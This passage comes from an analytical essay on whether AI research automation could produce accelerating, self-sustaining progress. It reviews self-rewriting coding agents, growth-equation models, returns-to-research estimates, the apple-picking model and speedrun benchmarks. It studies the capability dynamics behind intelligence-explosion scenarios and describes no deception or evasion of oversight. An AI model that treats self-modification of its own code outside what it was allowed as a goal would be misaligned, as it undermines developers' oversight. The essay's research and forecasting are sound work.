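The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, and another model analyzes its failures and proposes an improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code, while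 the underlying language model stays the same. The system tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system doesn't always pick the best agent. It picks at random, with each agent's chances proportional to

*w* = *s* ÷ (1 + *n*), where *s* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))).

Here *a* is the agent's test score from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of working versions (offspring) it has produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 given to an agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has none. The rule favours high-scoring agents at first, but shifts towards weaker ones as the high-scoring agents accumulate offspring.

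On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 percent to 50 percent. Without the archive of earlier versions, each new version could modify only the most recent one, and the score reached just 23 percent. Removing the archive takes away the ability to go back after a bad change, but each agent still inherits its predecessor's code.

Another version kept the archive but always extended the best agent so far, and it reached 39.7 percent. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to return to a good version. The remaining ten points come from sometimes extending an agent other than the best one so far. In the main run, two of the final winner's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, and a system that always extended the best agent would probably not have built on them.

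Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better agents are better at making improvements. They kept the archive but had the original agent make every modification. Scores rose at first, then tapered off and ended at 39 percent, 11 points below the full system. That gap is evidence of compounding by the second route, in which research improves the researcher. It isn't conclusive, because a run took two weeks and luck can affect a single run's score. The pattern was the same on a second coding test, Polyglot, where the full system scored 38 percent, compared with 28 percent when the original agent made the changes and 14 percent without the archive. Three runs of the full system on that test gave similar scores.

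The improvements were mostly better editing tools and procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing among them. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside the agent evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5 percent of the problems, compared with 19 percent inside the original agent. The evolved agent also doubled the original's score on Polyglot. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point on that benchmark when given either of two other models. Zhang and colleagues also count this as successful transfer, though the gain seems small for that claim.

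*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one of several successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants). This fits the earlier finding that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve.

In the original system, people wrote the step that decides what kind of change to propose, and they designed it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most informative successor, lets agents rewrite that step too and tests the resulting system on other kinds of work. The tasks included predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected papers and designing the reward that teaches a simulated robot to move.

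The archive raised scores here too. Over five runs, the median score for paper decisions was 0.71 with the archive and 0 without it, and the median for robotics was 0.37 with it and 0.12 without. The zero is misleading because the starting agent failed at paper decisions by giving its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned something general about how to improve. They took agents that had evolved on those two tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the part of each agent that makes modifications and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The evolved agents reached a median score of 0.63, while the original agent stayed at 0. Transferring only the part that makes modifications gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that does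 the task gave 0.10.

Some of what the agents learned was how to run the improvement cycle itself. Without being told to, they added a record of how each earlier version had scored and a memory of what had gone wrong, which later versions consulted. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that agents can improve the process of improvement.

The advantage didn't last in a longer test, with 200 rounds and agents free to keep modifying every part of their code. The evolved agents reached 0.64 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. This would be expected if both were approaching the same ceiling, perhaps one set by the language model, which neither could change. A grader designed by people scored 0.67, and agents that started from it raised the score to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

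Of the six experiments in the table, only AgentRxiv and the two self-rewriting systems also tested a version with less access to earlier results, so it is less certain that the gains in the other three came from building on earlier work.

| Experiment | What agents passed on | Gain | Where it flattened | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRxiv | Papers | 70.2% to 78.2% on maths problems; 73–74% without access | After about 10 papers without access; no clear plateau in 40 papers with it | Yes to most other tests and models, with smaller average gains |
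| Autoresearch | Training code | 11% less training time | Unknown after two days | Yes, to a larger but still small model |
| NanoGPT speedrun agents | Code, notes and run logs, plus human entries | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for people | No gain when every idea had to be new | Not tested |
| Anthropic's alignment agents | Forum posts and code | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people | Close to the maximum score | Strong for maths, partial for code, no clear gain in a production model |
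| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' own code | 20% to 50% on software problems; 23% without the archive | Unknown after 80 rounds | Good from SWE-bench, weak from Polyglot |
| Hyperagents | The agents' own code, including how they make changes | 0.06 to 0.37 in robotics; 0.12 without the archive | Head start on a new task nearly gone after 200 rounds | Yes, for the method of improvement |

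## When results speed up later results: the growth equation

None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the agents' gains would keep speeding up later research or die away. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, but they find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 for the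 third.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, so progress speeds up. The break-even point is where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

Only the number of researchers grows in this model, not their ability, so it fits the human-level case.

### The equation and its threshold

The standard equation for this process comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the economist who later modelled ideas as recipes:

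d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant reflecting how productive each one is. The duplication parameter, λ, describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, the speed rises by only 41 percent. The depletion parameter, β, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find.

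Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

If *L* stays fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. With β at 0.5, for example, it halves each time *A* quadruples. A fixed staff can keep making progress forever, but not at a steady percentage rate. The number of researchers has to keep growing for that. If the number grows by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that percentage.

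The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or *r*. When *r* is 2, each doubling of research effort eventually doubles efficiency twice. Economists can estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

When AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on efficiency. If *C* is the computing available to run them and *A* is the number of researchers that each unit of computing supports, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

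d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, meaning *r* is above 1, and falls if *r* is below 1. A one-off purchase of more chips raises the growth rate immediately, but it doesn't change whether growth then speeds up or slows down.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If β − λ is 0.2, each takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes 0.87 times as long. The table shows examples in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

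| | β = 0.8 (*r* = 0.75) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.4 (*r* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five doublings, in months | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.4 |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 121 months | 60 months | 35 months |

In the last column, the doubling times shrink so fast that any number of doublings would fit into 46 months. The equation implies infinite efficiency at 46 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

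While *r* determines whether growth speeds up, λ affects how sharply. If *r* were still 1.5 but λ were 0.2, each doubling would take 0.95 times as long as the last, and years might pass before anyone noticed the acceleration.

AI software can still improve a lot when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

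### Estimates of the returns to research

In most industries, research has become much less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Even so, chips have some of the best returns on record, because the industry made so much progress while its research became less productive. According to the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the productivity of chip research fell by about 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year while annual growth was only 1.5 percent, so β is over 3. These calculations take λ to be 1, so *r* is 1/β.

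For software, the main estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. The best data are on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record the tests they run and the playing strength each change adds. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* at 0.83 from these data, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out a value above it.

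The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software, as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Field | *r* | What the estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| Crops | 0.14 to 0.4 | Yields and research effort |
| US economy | about 0.3 | Productivity and research effort |
| Chess engine | 0.8 | Playing strength and number of tests |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | Solver efficiency and number of authors |
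| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training efficiency and number of authors |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Data efficiency and number of authors |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Solver efficiency and number of authors |
| Computer chips | 5 | Chip density and research effort |

The crop figures leave out one cotton series in which research became more productive over time. Some cancer research also became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. So β need not be constant, and research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

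Software seems to have better returns than most of the economy, but none of the software estimates of *r* is clearly above 1. For image recognition, the 90 percent range is 0.8 to 2.4. Each of the four estimates based on author counts measures progress with a single figure, the average growth rate over several years. Epoch AI combined each figure with a broad prior assumption about *r*, and it rightly gives more weight to the chess result.

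### From past software to automated researchers

These estimates describe human researchers with ever more computing power. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden try to convert them into a figure for fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with 1.4, the estimate for image recognition, and adjust it five times:

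1. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can also produce more capable AI, which they count as equivalent to having extra copies.
2. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting.
3. They lower it to 3, because the computing available for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear each time hardware reaches a new scale.
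5. They lower it to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software approaches its limits.

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent.

The adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the estimate far more than the data do. The first two together nearly triple it, and the last three together cut it by about 70 percent. A small change to any of them could reverse the answer. For example, the factor of 2 in the first step is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would make the final figure about 1.0.

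That first step also gives credit for researchers becoming smarter, so the estimate no longer describes human-level research. Eth and Davidson think the cost of running AI probably falls about as fast as the cost of training it. If so, and if researchers only become more numerous, the doubling no longer applies and the final figure is about 0.6. At that figure, progress by a growing population of human-level researchers would probably slow down, although the range is wide enough to include acceleration.

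A company wouldn't have to leave its automated researchers at human level. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the basic model a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound. At any point, the researchers could work on making AI smarter instead of cheaper, and the best strategy would presumably combine both.

Davidson and Houlden also let *r* fall steadily as software improves, until it reaches zero at some limit. They guess that this limit is between a million and ten quadrillion times the efficiency of the first fully automated systems. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is in the middle of that range, progress would accelerate only until software had improved roughly 70-fold, when *r* would drop below 1.

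Their simulations still give a 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten. Much of this comes from the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which they put at about eightfold, rather than from later acceleration.

### Why the estimates are weak

Counting authors or papers is a crude way to measure research effort. A count of papers on language processing, for instance, misses the work on residual connections, a technique from image recognition that is now used in language models. Counting staff at AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than the companies. Including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and so raise the estimate of *r*.

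The measures of progress don't quite fit the model either. The feedback loop depends on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers, but the image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a system needs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two further errors in some analyses, and correcting them has opposite effects. These analyses use estimates of software progress that are too low, and correcting the estimates makes acceleration look more likely. But the analyses also ignore innovations that, like the Transformer, help mainly at large scale, and counting these makes progress on a fixed stock of chips look harder.

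Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the software data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to chips. How far extra researchers could make up for scarce computing power is unknown. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results from two versions of its model.

Jones devised his equation for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply that effort a thousandfold in a short time. Taken literally, the equation implies that a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. This is absurd because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

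Eth and Davidson's best guess is that *r* for AI software on fixed hardware might be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and the threshold is well inside that range.

### A condition that doesn't rely on counting researchers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, takes a more general approach, without assuming that better AI is equivalent to a certain number of extra workers. It uses the total elasticity, which is how much faster, in percent, efficiency would improve if it were already 1 percent higher and all outside inputs stayed the same. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total elasticity above 1.

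Efficiency can affect later progress by several routes. The total elasticity is the product of the elasticities along each route, summed over all routes. The basic model has two routes. Higher efficiency makes the next improvement harder or easier to find, which contributes 1 − β, and provides more researchers, which contributes λ. The total is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, as before.

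For real AI systems, the second route passes through capability, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

*r* × (gain in research effort from more capability) × (gain in capability from more efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, 1 percent more efficiency corresponds to about 0.065 points on the index, so a one-point gain takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency. They set *r* to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, 15 percent more efficiency requires 15 percent more research effort. A one-point gain therefore supplies the extra effort needed for the next one if it makes research 15 percent more productive.

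For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence from studies that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain in productivity over the same 16 points.

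Even 9 percent is probably too high an average for the whole period. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and working faster on their own tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research needs more than labour. But the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points may therefore be worth more than the average, though nobody has published the figures that would show this.

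The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on *r*. If *r* were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31 percent. If *r* were above roughly 1.8, a gain of 9 percent would be enough, and 1.8 is well within the range for image recognition. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would put *r* at about 2. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

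The conclusion that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun is more likely right than wrong, but the margin is too small for much confidence. AI companies could greatly improve the estimate by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents.

The condition could hold at first and later fail. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45 percent. Cutting it to a tenth again saves only another 4.5 percent of the original total, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to be more useful for work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than for designing new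 kinds of model.

Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get better and better at optimising algorithms, and so keep the loop going, without improving nearly as much at other work.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

In the growth equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, someone has to find the improvement, build it into a new system, perhaps train that system for months, and then use it to find the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

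The most favourable version of the equation has no duplication and no depletion, so λ is 1, β is 0 and the exponent 1 + λ − β is 2. If *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of *A*² per year, it becomes infinite after one year. If the improvements arrive only once a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after four years. *A* still grows much faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of improvements fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

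For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, the loop has to get shorter without limit, and quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit in before that date. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into two years, but trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't fit into any finite time. Ord proves that *A* becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the trip times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one, so larger improvements can't compensate for trips that don't shorten quickly enough.

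This matters in practice because real loops have a minimum length. According to Ord, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving the main training of a model takes months, and improving the software around a model takes seconds. The shortest loops also tend to run out of improvements soonest, because they leave the model itself unchanged. The self-rewriting agents in *Hyperagents* fit this pattern, since their head start faded.

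Training could get faster too. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to cut training time to a third, and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective computing. If it kept doing this, the loop would keep getting shorter. Davidson and Houlden simulated using some of the progress to shorten training runs, and their main conclusions hardly changed. But the loop can't keep shrinking indefinitely, and Ord thinks each kind of loop will eventually reach a minimum length.

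If so, growth would plausibly go through several stages. Suppose each trip round the loop improves efficiency by 50 percent. While people do the research and a trip takes a year, efficiency grows by 50 percent a year. As AI takes over and the trip shortens to three months, the growth rate climbs until efficiency is increasing about fivefold a year. Once the trip can't get any shorter, growth stays exponential at that higher rate, then slows as improvements run out. Growth could keep accelerating beyond that point only if each trip brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

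A temporary acceleration of this kind could still be enormous. If automation made progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as many advances as a decade did before.

It also means that we could infer little about where the process was heading from a few months of rising growth rates. If monthly growth went from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising that way forever, it would look explosive, but efficiency would never become infinite. Likewise, a measured elasticity above 1 is evidence of acceleration over the range measured, but only weak evidence about what comes after it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of their models and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

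## Why a fixed level of ability runs out of reachable results

Some improvements may be beyond a given generation of AI, and more copies of that AI won't find them. The growth equation leaves out this limit because it assumes that any researcher could find the next improvement, given enough time. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI with this limit to an apple-picking robot that is cheap and quick but can't reach the top of the tree.

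### The apple-picking model

Reach (*h*) is the share of possible improvements that a given generation of AI is able to find at all. People can find all of them, only more slowly. The share that nobody has found yet is:

share unfound = *h* × e^(−*x* − *y*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*y*)

Here *x* is the amount of agent work multiplied by the rate at which agents find what they can reach, and *y* is the same product for human work. The first term covers the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

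Suppose *h* is 0.6, no improvements have been found yet, and one block of agent work finds 90 percent of the improvements within reach. That leaves 46 percent of all improvements unfound: 6 percent within reach and 40 percent beyond it. A second equal block finds 90 percent of the 6 percent still within reach, which leaves 40.6 percent unfound. More agent work cannot bring the figure below 40 percent. Now suppose that a block of human work costs the same and finds 30 percent of whatever is left, easy or hard.

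| Blocks of work | Unfound, agents only | Unfound, people only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 70% |
| 2 | 40.6% | 49% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 34% |

The agents are ahead after two blocks but behind after three. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one human, "but two agents are not as good as two humans". In one place they estimate that the agents of March 2026 could match about a week of professional work, and in another around a month, so the estimate is very loose.

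Using both agents and people works best, since one block of each leaves 32 percent unfound, less than two blocks of either kind would leave. In this example, a company should switch from agents to people after about nine tenths of the first agent block, because after that people find more for the same money. People still find 30 percent of the remainder per block, as they would have without the agents. AI therefore gives research a one-time jump, whereas in the growth equation a larger research workforce raises the rate of progress for as long as it stays larger.

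The two models differ because the growth equation records progress as a single number. If two laboratories have each found 54 percent of all improvements, one using only agents and the other only people, the growth equation gives them the same level of technology and the same prospects. But the agent-only laboratory has 6 percent of improvements left within the agents' reach and 40 percent beyond it, while the other has about 28 percent within the agents' reach and 18 percent beyond it. Another block of agent work would leave 40.6 percent unfound in the agent-only laboratory and 21 percent in the other.

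The returns to research estimated from past software progress might therefore not apply to agents that can find only one kind of improvement. People produced nearly all of that progress, and they could find both kinds.

The sharp limit is a simplification. Suppose the agents could find hard improvements, but at a hundredth of the rate they find easy ones. They would need about 30 blocks of work to find half of the hard improvements, while people would need about two. Progress would continue, but so slowly that the company would still want to switch.

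### When each generation reaches further

AI research can get past the limit because some of the improvements agents find make the next generation of AI more capable. In a second version of the model, each generation finds everything it can, and the total found so far determines how far the next generation can reach.

Imagine ranking improvements on a scale of difficulty. Let *d* be the number of unfound improvements per step of difficulty just above the current limit, and let *g* be the number of steps that each of them adds to the next generation's limit. The process sustains itself if

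*d* × *g* > 1

Suppose there are 20 unfound improvements per step and each raises the limit by 0.04 steps, so the product is 0.8. A generation that gets one step further finds 20 improvements, which take the next generation 0.8 steps further. The generation after that gets 0.64 steps further, and so on, until the limit has risen by five steps in total and stops. With 30 improvements per step, the product is 1.2, and each advance is larger than the last.

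Improvements may be plentiful at one level of difficulty and sparse at the next, so a process that starts well can still stall. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and don't estimate either quantity. They guess that the main training of a model has relatively few easy improvements left, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Prompts and the software around a model are cheap to test, so agents should do better there.

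### The contest to speed up GPT-2 training

The best evidence on how far a fixed level of ability can get comes from the original nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as they can.

The most famous human contribution is Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21 percent in October 2024. Developers have since used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. Two of the first records to credit an AI system were improvements of about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, and the other merged two GPU operations.

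This comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems, because Muon was the third record, when there was much more time to save. Six later human records that METR examined gained between 0.3 and 3.1 percent each. Station, another of the AI systems, found that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

Deep ideas also contributed less to the overall gain than shallower ones did. METR attributes a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup up to March 2026 to ideas of shallow or moderate depth, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ones, including Muon. On this evidence, researchers with limited reach could have made most of the progress. However, the figures count only each idea's direct effect, and many later records built on the deep ideas.

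METR (2026) then tested the apple-picking model more directly. It gave agents based on six AI models the 78th record, about 86 seconds, as a starting point, and let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days on running costs and experiments. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent speedup. It used this estimate to calculate each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same speedup and beyond which people are better value.

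The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5, with a horizon of $2,300, gained about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, with a horizon of $3,300, gained about 1.5 percent. These gains are roughly what one or two human records would add. By contrast, as people cut the record from three minutes to a minute and a half, each 1 percent improvement cost them about the same, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

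The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two newest models' changes good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings, but it also reorganised how the program loads its data, which the maintainer thought was the best idea of the batch.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could gain 1 percent for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and the 78th record already included changes that earlier AI systems had found. But unlike in the model, the newer AI models' gains in METR's results kept growing by roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. Such returns diminish steeply but don't level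 off at a ceiling.

AI systems have since made larger contributions. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This improvement of nearly 3 percent is about as large as that of a good late human record.

Progress has been faster in the version of the contest that counts training steps. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, tested 18 models without internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, below the 2,930 that Prime Intellect's best agent had reached in May with access to human entries.

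Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its returns clearly diminished, as the model predicts, but it was still finding improvements late in the run. Newer AI models got much further in one day, with Opus 4.8 saving 110 steps, Opus 5 saving 245 and Fable 5 saving 280. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reported that agents still struggled to reproduce known improvements from this contest, even with detailed hints.

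The stronger models got further and were better at testing ideas, but their ideas were no more original. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect found that almost every model came up with the same winning methods. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments, went back to failed ideas after the method had changed, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after a single run, or because of a bug in their own code.

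The results a model can reach depend partly on whether it can recognise a small gain. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) similarly argues that self-improving systems in general tend to plateau at a level set by their ability and by how well they measure improvement. Better measurement could therefore let a model reach more results even if its underlying ability stays the same.

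When no single change helped any more, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made things worse separately but better together. The apple-picking model leaves out this source of gains because it treats each improvement as independent of the others.

### Open-ended research questions

Much research lacks the clear score that the speedrun has. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for GPUs. Researchers who wrote the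 original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU experiments, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

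More resources would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it. The system's AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better approach.

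Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The scores were low enough that this probably didn't change the verdict. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in much the same ways.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expect agents to speed up narrow, easily checked work but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they were already known for their position in this debate. The main difficulty with their view is that making AI more efficient is itself easily checked work, as they point out, and efficiency drives the loop in the growth equation. Agents with no talent for open-ended questions could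 still keep that loop going until they ran out of improvements they could find.

A larger test in October 2026 covered newer models and other sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-ups to their own papers and state what each would have to show to succeed. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition.

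That standard is very strict. Nearly all the submissions lacked some required file or record, while 83 missed the scientific targets and the other 52 did not. Newer models also came closer to meeting the standard. Claude Opus 4.8 met 60 percent of the conditions specific to each project, Opus 5.5 met 80 percent, and GPT-6 Astra did best with 84 percent. But GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its score may be too high.

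Lee and colleagues found no sign that the same agent did better on projects where it worked longer. This is what one would expect if ability were the limit, but it is weak evidence because harder projects may have taken longer.

### What could keep extending the reach

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, noticed a similar pattern in the open problems left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, mainly by "knocking off the easiest of the problems", and about six hundred remained. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high, clearing the low walls in a mountain range but leaving no markers on the higher ones for anyone else to follow. If so, failed attempts at the hard problems give later agents nothing to build on, which makes running out of reachable problems a more serious limit than it appears.

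Tao also expected a few more problems to become solvable with the next big advance in the models. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 went far beyond that. They are a good reason not to treat the limits of one generation of models as the limits of AI, even though agents doing machine learning research have yet to produce anything comparable to the Muon optimizer.

New models now arrive so often that a company may never notice when one runs out of improvements it can find. If successive models can find 60, 70 and then 80 percent of possible improvements, progress could look smooth even when each model quickly finds everything it can.

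This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI progress to stall soon. But it doesn't show that the condition for escape holds, because a new model may reach further due to more computing power or people's ideas. To find out, a company would have to work out how much of each new model's improvement came from the agents' own discoveries.

A deep discovery can also put new improvements within easy reach. After people invented Muon, others published variants with names like NorMuon, MuonEq and Contra-Muon, and Prime Intellect's agents spent much of their time in May testing, tuning and combining them. The basic apple-picking model leaves out this effect, so it underestimates how much agents can do alongside people who keep making such discoveries. Agents working alone would have to make such discoveries themselves, or their progress would slow down as they used up the improvements that the last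 one made possible.

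## Duplicated work, sequential steps and scarce computing

Even if plenty of improvements are within the agents' reach, twice as many agents may not find them twice as fast. A furniture company that doubles its workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can repeat everything it did before. But in research, a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Some research steps also have to wait for others, and experiments need computing that extra researchers don't supply.

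The growth equation accounts for duplicated work through the parameter λ, but it puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, every hundredfold increase in researchers gives a tenfold speedup, no matter how many are already working in the field.

### Dividing up the work

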